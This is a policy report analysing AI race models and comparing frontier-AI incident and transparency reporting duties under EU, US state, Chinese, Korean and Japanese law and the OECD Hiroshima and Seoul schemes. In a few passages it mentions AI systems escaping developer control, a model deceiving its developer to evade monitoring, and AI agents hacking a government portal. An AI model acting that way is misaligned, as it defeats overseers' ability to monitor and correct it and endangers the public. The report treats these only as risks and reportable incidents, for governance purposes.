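A wide gap looks safe in the limiting case partly because only the winner can cause a disaster. The laggard's own safety level is (1 − η) × min(1, Δ/η). When η is 0.9, that is 0.07 for a laggard 0.6 behind and never more than 0.1, so the laggard takes very little care. This does no harm in the model because the laggard always loses and never uses its technology. In AI, however, the company in second place also releases its models, and one of them could help a terrorist or escape its developer's control.

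In an extension of the model, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser cause a disaster too. If the loser's safety counts as much as the winner's and η is 0.9, the level of safety both states choose without information falls by up to 45%, because each state bears the full disadvantage of its own caution but gets less of the benefit. In their simulations, risk also rose with private and public information as the loser's choices mattered more.

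A laggard may also gamble because it is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies states that can wait until they learn to use a technology safely. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is not very capable, it uses the risky technology only if it catches up. If the rivals are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly close behind, it cuts corners in the hope of getting ahead. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

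Both states already know each other's capabilities in that model, so it does not measure the effect of disclosure. But it suggests that when enmity is high, only a very wide gap in capabilities is reassuring. Proof that China was slightly behind the US, for example, could be more dangerous than proof that the two were level.

### More racers and moving capabilities

The models leave out several features of AI development that could change the effect of disclosure, including the number of competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries. Most are probably not serious contenders, but several leading American companies compete with each other as well as with China.

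Armstrong and colleagues' formulas also cover races with more than two teams. With μ at 2 and enmity at 0.9, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 30% to 64% under private information and from 38% to 64% under public information. At these values, the extra teams make the race much more dangerous but also remove almost all of the difference that disclosure makes.

Emery-Xu and colleagues' model also fixes capabilities at the start of a race, although they change during real races. They argue that races are usually too short for states to increase their budgets much, but their own example of the Space Race suggests otherwise. The US spent more than 4% of its federal budget on NASA from 1964 to 1966. A country that learns it is behind in AI could similarly build more data centres, train more researchers or copy the leader's models. This could make disclosure more dangerous than the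 model implies, even if nobody cuts safety at first.

There may also be no single moment when one country wins. If AI improves through a long series of releases, losing one round matters less, and the threat of retaliation in later rounds can keep both countries careful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that losing is much less frightening if AI does not give the winner a decisive strategic advantage (lasting dominance over its rivals). In the model, this would mean lower enmity, η. If η fell from 0.9 to 0.3, a leader with a lead of 0.1 would choose safety of 0.33 instead of 0.11.

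The basic model also assumes a disaster hurts both states equally. A dangerous AI system released in one country might mostly harm another, which would give the first country less reason to be careful. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let states differ in how much they mind a disaster, a careful state responded to a careless rival by cutting its own safety. They suggest democracies are the more careful states, but the evidence they cite is about military casualties and may not apply to AI.

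Finally, the states in these models do not choose what to reveal, whereas real governments do and can lie. A state that wants its rival to give up has a reason to exaggerate its lead, as Khrushchev did. Secrecy may also be harder to maintain than the private-information case suggests. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which examines a race to build AI far more capable than humans, argues that such a project would probably be too large to hide. If a rival can already estimate a country's capability from its data centres and released models, an official report adds less information and therefore less danger.

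### Disclosing safeguards instead

A government can reveal how careful it is without revealing its capabilities. The three cases in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model differ only in what states know about capability. In all three, each state works out what level of safety its rival will choose but cannot commit to its own level in advance.

Under the same equations, the two equally capable states with *m* at 10 and η at 0.9 both choose safety of 0.22 and face a 78% risk of disaster. Suppose instead that one could commit to safety of 0.8 and prove it. The other's best response would be about 0.65, because its rival would be slower and it would no longer need to cut safety so much to win. The risk of disaster would fall to about 33%. The state that commits would win only 18% of the time, but its expected payoff would still rise from 0.12 to 0.19, because it prefers losing safely to a likely disaster.

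This depends on the commitment being visible and hard to reverse. If the careful state could secretly drop its safeguards later, its rival would expect it to do so, and both would return to 0.22. Evidence that a developer cannot easily remove its safeguards later is therefore more useful than a description of its current ones.

*The Manhattan Trap* gives another reason to reveal restraint. It models the race as a trust dilemma, like the stag hunt, so knowing a rival's intentions matters more to a government than knowing how good the rival's models are.

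Sharing safety methods creates a different problem. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that making a technology safer can encourage states to deploy a more powerful version of it, much as better brakes can encourage drivers to go faster. This can cancel the benefit or even increase the risk. If a US company showed Chinese developers how to stop a model from helping with cyberattacks, that model might become safer, but the developers might also release a more capable one sooner.

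It is hard to report a danger without also reporting a capability. A test result showing that a model can break into an electricity grid's control systems is a warning, but also evidence of how good the model is at hacking. A developer could reduce this problem by reporting that the model crossed an agreed danger threshold, without giving its score, and describing the safeguards in more detail. The recipient would learn that it needed to prepare, but not exactly how far ahead or behind it was.

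### Is the race between the US and China decisive?

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology builds on an existing one and researchers know how to turn resources into progress, and low when researchers have to search through many ideas to find one that works. AI could fit either description. If better models keep coming from more chips and data, the country with more of both can be fairly confident of staying ahead. If the next big advance depends on a new idea, a smaller laboratory might find it first.

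Governments' beliefs may matter as much as the truth, since those beliefs determine how much safety they give up. The paper warns that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can itself make a race riskier. A government that publishes impressive test scores may therefore increase the danger both by showing its rival that the gap is narrow and by convincing the rival that a small lead will settle the race.

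The evidence on the size of the gap is weak. Neither Trump's claim of a lead of at least a year nor The Straits Times' phrase "slightly behind" is a measurement, and Trump had a reason to make the lead sound large. Comparing released models would give better evidence, but it could miss a more capable model that a company was using only internally.

Even an accurate estimate of the lead in months would need converting into the model's units. Giving up all safety is worth one unit of capability, so a rough conversion is to divide the lead by the time the laggard would save by dropping all its safety work. If it would save three months, a one-year lead is four units, and in the limiting case with η at 0.9 the leader can be fully safe. If it would save two years, the same lead is half a unit and the leader's safety falls to 0.56. With a two-month lead, the leader's safety would be 0.74 if the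 laggard would save three months and 0.09 if it would save two years.

A developer that is a year behind probably could not catch up by skipping a few weeks of testing before release, but it might by dropping every restriction on how its AI agents do research, if those agents were responsible for much of the progress. Disclosure could therefore become riskier as developers automate more of their work, even if the lead in months stayed the same.

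A country that is far ahead gains from proving it, since its rival then has less reason to race. If the US refused to provide proof, China might conclude that the American lead was small. But the US might also refuse because the proof would expose military or commercial secrets, so China could not infer much from the refusal.

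## What must developers already report under national laws?

Most of what governments could tell one another about frontier models comes from developers, and several laws now require developers to report some of it. The laws differ in which companies they cover, what companies must report, and whether the reports go to a regulator or the public. In the American rows of the table, a large developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

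| Regime | Who is covered | What the authority receives | What the developer publishes | Incident deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act and code of practice | General-purpose models, with stricter duties presumed above 10^25 operations | The Commission's AI Office: notice of crossing the threshold, safety framework, full model report, incident reports | Summary of training content; shortened framework and model report where these help to assess or reduce risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
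| California: SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with fuller duties for large developers | Office of Emergency Services: incident reports, regular summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework (large developers) and model report | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York: RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, for models with a link to New York | An office in the Department of Financial Services: as in California, plus owners and contacts | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
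| Illinois: SB 315, with framework and audit duties from January 2028 | As in California | Emergency management agency and Attorney General: as in New York, plus a redacted audit report | As in California, plus an audit summary and the redacted audit report | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| China: generative AI measures | Services for the public in mainland China, with no computing or revenue threshold | Cyberspace Administration: security assessment and algorithm filing for services that can influence public opinion; reports of illegal content | Intended users and uses of the service | No fixed number of days in the measures | Penalties under other laws; suspension of the service |
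| South Korea: AI Basic Act | Safety duties for systems above 10^26 operations that meet further criteria | Ministry of Science and ICT: results of risk assessment and mitigation | Notice to users that they are dealing with AI | None fixed | 30 million won (about $20,000) |
| Japan: AI promotion act | AI businesses in general, with no threshold | Nothing routinely; companies should cooperate with government requests | Nothing | None | None |

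### Europe: full reports to the regulator

In the EU, a developer's first reporting duty can arise before the model exists. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. *Recital 112*, part of the AI Act's preamble as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that training takes considerable planning and that developers allocate computing in advance. A developer therefore usually knows well before training ends that a model will cross the threshold.

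The threshold is only a presumption, and a developer can argue against classification when it notifies the Commission. The European Commission's *Article 51* also lets the Commission classify a model that used less computing if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission must publish a list of the models it classifies, so foreign governments can at least see which ones the EU takes most seriously.

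Articles 53 and 55 of the EU's AI Act contain the main duties. All developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content, and most must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers. If a model has systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act gives few details about these further duties, and the safety chapter of the code of practice contains most of them. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in 2025. A company that does not sign must show another way that it complies with the Act.

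Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and, normally by the time of release, a model report. The report describes how the developer tested the model, what it found, what outside evaluators concluded and why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The code allows a signatory to redact the AI Office's copy only where national security laws that apply to the signatory require it. American national security law could therefore require an American developer to withhold information from the AI Office.

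The code also sets deadlines for a first incident report. A developer has two days if a model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer sends updates while the incident continues and a final report once it is over. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

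### Three American states

California relies more on publication. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), large developers send the state only two things beyond what they must publish. These are incident reports and, usually every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold publish much shorter model reports, with details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. They must also report incidents, but the civil penalty applies only to large developers.

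SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would also have to give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade its developer's or user's control, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, counts only if it leads to death or injury, as does losing control of a model. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count without hurting anyone, but only if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. If nobody was hurt when OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government portal in 2026, California's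 law may not have required a report.

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that its obligations were too broad and not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then brought it closer to California's law. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, so that a first violation now costs at most $1 million and a later one $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

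The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which replaced the original text, still differs from California's SB 53 in some ways. The 72-hour deadline starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait for a full investigation. Large developers must file a statement of their owners and contacts, and the state can add reporting duties by regulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York exempts universities and limits its law to models with a link to the state, while California wrote SB 53 to apply beyond its borders.

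Illinois went further by requiring audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026 and called on states to create a national framework in the absence of federal rules, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, which Wilson Sonsini describes as the first such requirement in the US. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. It also gives the auditor access to unredacted versions of the developer's published documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies.

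The audit covers compliance with the law's framework and publication duties. An auditor can report that a developer ran the tests it promised to run, but does not have to repeat them. Illinois also requires developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that others can check claims about models more easily. A foreign institute could then compare many companies' reports without copying results by hand.

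All three laws can apply to developers abroad. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. A state can therefore get information about a foreign model directly from its developer, as a condition of doing business there, without an agreement with the developer's government.

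### What federal law leaves out

No US federal statute written for frontier AI requires developers to announce training runs, publish test results or report incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold the states later adopted, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* describes federal policy as favouring voluntary, industry-led measures, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology acting as a standards body rather than an enforcement agency.

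The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is consistent with that approach. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of these requires a company to report to a government, whether American or foreign. An auditor could tell a company's board that its safeguards had failed without any official finding out. The accord also has no legal force, so a company that dismissed its auditor would not face a penalty of the kind Illinois can impose.

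Federal legislation could also reduce what developers have to disclose. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. If Congress passed a law that pre-empted state rules and required less publication, foreign governments would lose access to documents that are now public.

### China, South Korea and Japan

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They can cover a small chatbot but not a very capable model that a company uses only internally. If a service can influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. The assessment deals mostly with the training data and whether the model produces forbidden content, so it gives officials limited information about whether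 the model could, for example, break into an electricity grid.

In China, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Officials can also demand an explanation of the training data and algorithms. Under separate cybersecurity rules, in force since November 2025, most network operators must report relatively serious incidents within four hours. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 may influence how Chinese companies manage severe risks, but it is guidance and creates no legal duty to report.

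South Korea's AI Basic Act requires developers above its threshold to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and send the results to the science ministry. The largest foreign companies must appoint a representative in the country. The maximum fine is very small for a frontier developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

Japan's law asks companies to cooperate with the government but sets no penalty for those that decline. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and offer guidance.

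### One model in three markets

Suppose a Californian company with annual revenue of $2 billion has signed the EU code. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations at a steady pace over 100 days, so the model passes 10^25 operations on day 5 and 10^26 on day 50. The company offers the model in the EU, California and China, although leading American developers have generally stayed out of mainland China.

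| Stage | European AI Office | California's Office of Emergency Services | Cyberspace Administration of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A notice by day 19 at the latest, and earlier if the company already knew the run would cross the threshold | No notice of the run | No notice of the run |
| Before release | The company's safety framework | The published safety framework, which anyone can read | A security assessment covering training data and content |
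| Release | The full model report | The published model report, with any redactions | Details of the algorithm, within ten working days |
| Afterwards | An updated report if the risks change materially | A summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, usually every three months | Reports of illegal content, and answers to officials' questions |
| Someone steals the weights, but nobody is hurt | A report within five days | No report required, unless the theft causes catastrophic damage | Possibly a report within hours, if the theft falls under the cybersecurity rules |

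The European regulator would learn the most about the model, even though the company is American. Apart from information on internal use, California would know little more than the public until something went wrong. China would receive a detailed file on a different subject. If Chinese officials wanted to know whether the model could help with a cyberattack, they would probably learn more from the published Californian report than from their own filing system.

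Some facts would not reach any foreign government under these rules. The company would send its summaries of risks from internal use only to California. It would also report only to California if the model deceived it to get around its monitoring, unless the event also caused a harm that the EU counts as serious. The company wouldn't have to tell the EU or China about a more capable successor that it used only internally and did not plan to sell. Anything that American security law kept out of the European model report would also stay in the US.

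Military work is another gap. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between the developer and a federal agency. Foreign governments would therefore learn almost nothing from these laws about military and national security uses of AI, which probably worry them most.

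A government might have no such rules even though its hospitals use the model. It would have only the published documents and would not see the European report, the Chinese assessment or California's incident reports, even if the model had caused harm on its territory.

If the developer were Chinese, it would owe the same reports to the EU and, on Crowell & Moring's reading, to California. China's Data Security Law could block these reports, because it forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. An attorney general is probably such a body, though an emergency office is not obviously one. California could also find it hard to collect a penalty from a company with no staff or assets in the US.

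### How far one report could serve several regimes

The easiest way to write one report for several regimes would be to start with the European version, which needs the most detail, and shorten it for publication in the US. The EU code and SB 53 both cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, though only the code covers harmful manipulation. Both also cover safeguards and outside evaluators. The California, New York and Illinois laws all let a developer put the required facts in a larger document, so a single American edition would probably satisfy all three.

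Incident reports are harder to combine because the laws define incidents differently. The theft of weights in the example falls under the EU code but probably not under SB 53. A model's deception can fall under SB 53 but not the EU's definition, which requires harm. Two governments' yearly totals of reported incidents would therefore not be comparable. One government might also take the lack of a report from the other as evidence of safety, when the event was outside the other's definition.

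A shared first notice would still be possible. The state laws require little more than the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, and they let developers amend a report later. A developer could send those facts to every authority within two days, or 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger, and add what each one requires later. This would meet the European and American deadlines but not China's four-hour limit, where that applies. The notice would also need to state which legal definition the event met, so that officials abroad would not mistake a near miss for a disaster.

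Few laws accept compliance with another jurisdiction's rules. For incident reports, California and New York accept only federal rules in place of their own, and New York still requires copies of the reports. Illinois can accept a federal standard in place of its whole Act only if the standard requires equivalent audits.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February as SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for critical harms that they had not caused intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, developers would have had to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. They could have met this condition by agreeing to follow the EU's safety and security requirements, specifically those adopted under Article 56 of the AI Act, which covers codes of practice. SB 315, the law that Illinois enacted, has no such clause.

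SB 3444 shows that a legislature can rely on foreign rules without a treaty. But the bill tied recognition to a liability shield, which gives developers a reason to choose the easiest rules. It also would not have given Illinois a right to see the reports that developers sent to Brussels, so it would have saved companies some work but left the state with less information than if it had required copies.

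### Legal limits on sharing reports abroad

The EU has the clearest rule. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* explains that the Commission and member states may exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries where necessary, if they already have a confidentiality arrangement with that country that guarantees adequate protection. For example, the Commission could negotiate an arrangement with Japan and then share part of a model report, though it would not be required to share it.

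The same article preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including in cross-border cooperation. It does not specify whether this includes cooperation with countries outside the EU. A warning that leaves out trade secrets should be easier to send than the report it is based on, though governments have not yet decided how such warnings would work.

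California lists who may receive incident reports, and the list omits foreign governments. It does not cover the summaries on internal use, which only staff with a specific need to know may see. Illinois has a similar list. New York uses broader wording, which lets its office send incident reports and summaries of internal risks to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The Act does not define the phrase, so it might include a foreign regulator, but a cautious New York official would probably want legal advice before sending them to one.

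A Californian report would more likely reach other countries through the federal government, because the state can send it there. SB 53 does not specify what federal officials may then do with the report, but the federal Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information without legal authority. A developer could avoid this problem by agreeing in advance that officials may share its incident reports with named governments.

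China's generative AI measures also bar those who inspect a service from disclosing state secrets, trade secrets or personal information they learn in the process. The government decides what is a state secret, so it could still choose to share a finding with another country, but a regulator could not safely do so alone.

### Burden and secrecy

Companies object that reporting takes staff away from other work and that overlapping laws multiply the cost. The objection has some merit, because a large developer that operates everywhere must follow three similar American statutes and the European code. New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of running their schemes, and Illinois requires an annual audit, which adds to the expense.

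California's legislature answered the objection in the statute's findings, which state an aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The revenue threshold confines most of the duties to companies that can afford them. According to the findings, the main developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. For those companies, the law mostly makes an existing practice mandatory. Senator Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, said that states have a responsibility to confront catastrophic risks, according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*.

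A fixed computing threshold works for now, but it will cover more companies over time. Only a handful of models exceed 10^26 operations today, but Crowell & Moring cite projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will no longer be at the frontier. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes.

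The thresholds can also miss dangerous models. A well-funded laboratory with few customers could build one of the world's most capable models and stay below $500 million in revenue. It would have to publish only basic facts about the model and would not need a safety framework. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models may become catastrophically dangerous and left the matter to future legislation.

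Others object that reports reveal too much to attackers and competitors. The drafters reply that developers can redact what they publish and that incident reports are exempt from public-records laws. California's legislature explained in its findings that publishing incident reports could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

The reply addresses the fear of leaks better than the fear that companies will hide too much. Under SB 53, a developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. But the developer first decides what to redact, and a reader can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph contains instructions for an attack or an embarrassing test result. Oxford Law Blogs similarly describes trade-secret claims as a challenge for enforcing the AI Act. The Illinois audit helps because the auditor sees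 the full documents, but state officials are entitled only to a redacted version of the audit report.

The penalties also do little to deter a company that wants to hide something important. For the developer with $2 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $60 million in Europe and $1 million per violation, or 0.05% of revenue, in California. If an honest report would delay a major release by a month, the Californian fine would hardly affect the developer's decision about whether to report honestly. A foreign government that reads a Californian report should therefore rely more on the parts that an outside evaluator has signed than on the threat of a penalty.

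## Which international reporting schemes exist, and which have been proposed?

National laws produce different reports on the same model, and most foreign governments never see the most detailed ones. An international scheme could give every government the same information about companies in many countries. Existing schemes are voluntary and reveal more about companies' policies than about their models. Researchers have proposed stronger ones, under which a country that refused to take part could lose access to chips or export markets.

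### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The most developed scheme comes from the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies that includes the US and Japan. Its members launched the Hiroshima AI Process at their 2023 summit, and by December their ministers had adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code's 11 actions include assessing and reducing risks, reporting publicly, marking AI-generated content and developing technical standards. In 2024 the G7 asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, to find a way to monitor how organisations applied the code, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024).

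The OECD designed a questionnaire, tested it in the summer of 2024 and launched it in February 2025. The original version had 39 questions in seven sections: risk assessment, security, public reporting on AI systems, internal governance, marking of AI content, safety research and wider benefits to society. An organisation could write about one model or about everything it does, at any length. The OECD publishes the answers in full and asks organisations to update them every year.

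Everything in a report is public, and the OECD tells organisations to leave out confidential or sensitive information. A developer whose model could break into electricity grids would therefore not use its report to tell a foreign government which software was at risk. The report might explain how the developer tests whether its models can carry out cyberattacks and who decides on a release, but it would not have to include the results for that model. The next report might not be due for another 11 months.

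Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, organisations attest that their answers are true to the best of their knowledge. OECD staff check that the organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but not whether the answers are right. Participants appear on the OECD's website under a "HAIP Brand", which is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. The OECD can remove an organisation that gave false information or did not act as it reported, but an employee, journalist or competitor would probably have to find the problem first.

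### What the first reports contained

Nineteen organisations reported between February and April 2025, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*. The OECD analysed 20 reports in September 2025, and the first round produced 25 in total. Participants included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, several Japanese telecoms companies and a preparatory school in South Korea.

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises the findings of the September analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025). Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Companies that sell to consumers publish model reports, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclose through contracts, which foreign governments usually cannot read. Larger firms were trying out watermarks and other ways of marking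 AI content, but few organisations had adopted them.

Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, noted that many of the reports, despite their variety, emphasised EU legislation as a basis for companies' own governance. If companies in several countries already organise their safety work around the same law, their reports could become easier to compare without a new agreement between governments.

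Participants said that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. This helps the company, but it does not tell a foreign government how dangerous the company's models are. Participants also strongly objected to ranking the reports, because this could punish honesty. A company that admits to a failed safeguard could indeed rank below one that leaves such a failure out. But a government has to compare developers somehow if it wants to know which ones to worry about.

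### The Brookings study

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) examined the first round for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research organisations. It draws on the 24 reports filed by late November 2025, 110 survey responses, and interviews with people who had designed, used or observed the framework. The researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack, so the survey does not represent the field as a whole. Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed reports, and one of the researchers had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. The criticisms based on the reports are easier to trust than the survey results, because anyone can check them against the published text.

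They found the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on a model. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, meaning organisations that use or offer AI systems. The reports ranged from nine to 60 pages. According to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues, Anthropic's report was ten pages long and the Korean preparatory school's was 14. Anthropic publishes long model reports elsewhere, so the difference in length doesn't mean that the school tells the public more about its AI. About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to pages that can change, so a reader may later be unable to find what the organisation originally reported.

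It was also unclear who the reports were for. A hospital choosing a supplier needs to know a system's limits, while a foreign safety institute needs to know how the developer tested it for dangerous capabilities. A single public report can serve both only if it is fairly detailed, and most of the reports were not. About half of the survey respondents had heard of the framework but did not know it in detail.

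For relations between states, the most important criticism is that readers could verify almost nothing. Most organisations did not clearly separate existing practices from those they were planning or testing. They described red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or test scores. The questionnaire was partly responsible, since many of its questions covered whether an organisation did something but not how. Bogen and colleagues also suggest that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail than they could because they prefer to direct readers to documents they manage themselves.

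### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD (2026) launched a second version of the framework on 28 May, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It is simpler and more structured, and it separates model developers, application developers and deployers so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also covers AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence, and lets organisations refer to tools in an existing OECD catalogue. In its press release, the OECD emphasises small and medium-sized companies and says the changes extend the framework "beyond large model developers".

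The new categories partly answer the complaint about comparability, because a reader can now compare model developers more easily, without having to allow for a consultancy's answers to questions about training data. They do less to address the complaint about audience, because they sort organisations by what they do with AI rather than by who will read their reports.

Under the new version, the OECD still "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit. Bogen and colleagues had recommended that reports identify which parts an outsider had audited, who did the audit and what it found, but the OECD's list of main changes does not include this. They had also suggested a separate, lighter questionnaire for small organisations so that the main one could stay demanding, but the OECD simplified the main one instead.

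Participation has grown, though mostly among organisations that do not build frontier models. By the end of November 2026 the OECD listed 60 reports, 35 of them from 2026. Ten of the 35 came from France, which held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch. No French organisation had reported in the first round. The newcomers include the Paris transport operator RATP and a legal research company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft filed again, and the Canadian developer Cohere filed for the first time. More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list six months later.

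The number of reports is therefore a poor measure of what governments can learn from them about dangerous AI. A report from RATP might help another transport operator choose safer software, but it would not help Australia prepare for AI agents that can hack into a government portal.

Some improvements would take little effort. The OECD could ask developers to attach a fixed copy of each linked document, give the date and result of their latest tests for severe risks, and name anyone outside the company who had checked them. Governments could also reward good reports. Bogen and colleagues suggest taking reports into account in public procurement, and a ministry that buys AI could do so without a treaty. Business leaders might accept this if it meant fewer separate forms. In October 2026, a group of Japanese and US business leaders asked both governments to promote risk management based on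 the Hiroshima process, according to Jiji Press' *Japanese, U.S. Biz Leaders Call for AI Governance Cooperation*.

### Who is missing

No Chinese organisation appears on the list. To take part, an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adhered to the OECD's recommendation on AI. China is not an OECD member and does not appear to qualify in either of the other ways. DeepSeek and Alibaba probably could not file a report, so their absence is not evidence that they refused.

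The same rule excludes organisations from some countries that support the Hiroshima process. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 such countries, although they were unsure about three that are EU members. The 13 included the United Arab Emirates, home of G42, a company that has made unusually firm written promises to share information with governments. Bogen and colleagues recommend that the G7 change the rule to admit organisations from all the countries that support the process. Admitting China would be harder. The OECD describes one purpose of the framework as aligning AI development with democratic values, which gives the Chinese government little reason to encourage its companies to join.

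The list also lacks some companies from eligible countries, including Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral, although Mistral pledged in May to report. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, none of which has a Hiroshima report. Voluntary reporting may attract the companies with the most safety work to report, which would leave governments with the least information about the developers they should worry about most. The overlap between failing grades and missing reports is weaker evidence of this than it looks, because the index also gives companies credit for publishing information. Meta came fourth in the index without filing a report.

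### The Seoul pledges and their Chinese counterpart

In the Seoul commitments of 2024, companies also promised to publish safety frameworks. Unlike the Hiroshima framework, this scheme reached Chinese companies. Its signatories included 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the twelve signatories that had published a framework. It lists six that had not: the three Chinese signatories, Mistral, the American company Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the commitments nor published a framework. A foreign government would therefore have found no document under the Seoul scheme explaining how a leading Chinese developer would respond to a dangerous test result.

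Chinese industry has its own pledges, the AI Safety Commitments of the China AI Industry Alliance. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) describes them as focusing on compliance, transparency and controllability, and as encouraging companies to take primary responsibility for safety. The two sets of pledges could be a basis for cooperation, since companies on both sides accept that they have duties beyond the law. But "transparency" could mean anything from publishing test results to telling users that they are talking to a machine, so the use of the word in both sets does not show that companies have promised the same thing.

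The signatories of both pledges could publish a short document in the same format for each new model, stating which severe risks the company tested for, whether the model crossed the company's own threshold and what the company did next. Companies could do this without adopting each other's thresholds. Readers would at least be able to see whether "transparency" involved telling outsiders anything about danger.

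### What developers promise to disclose

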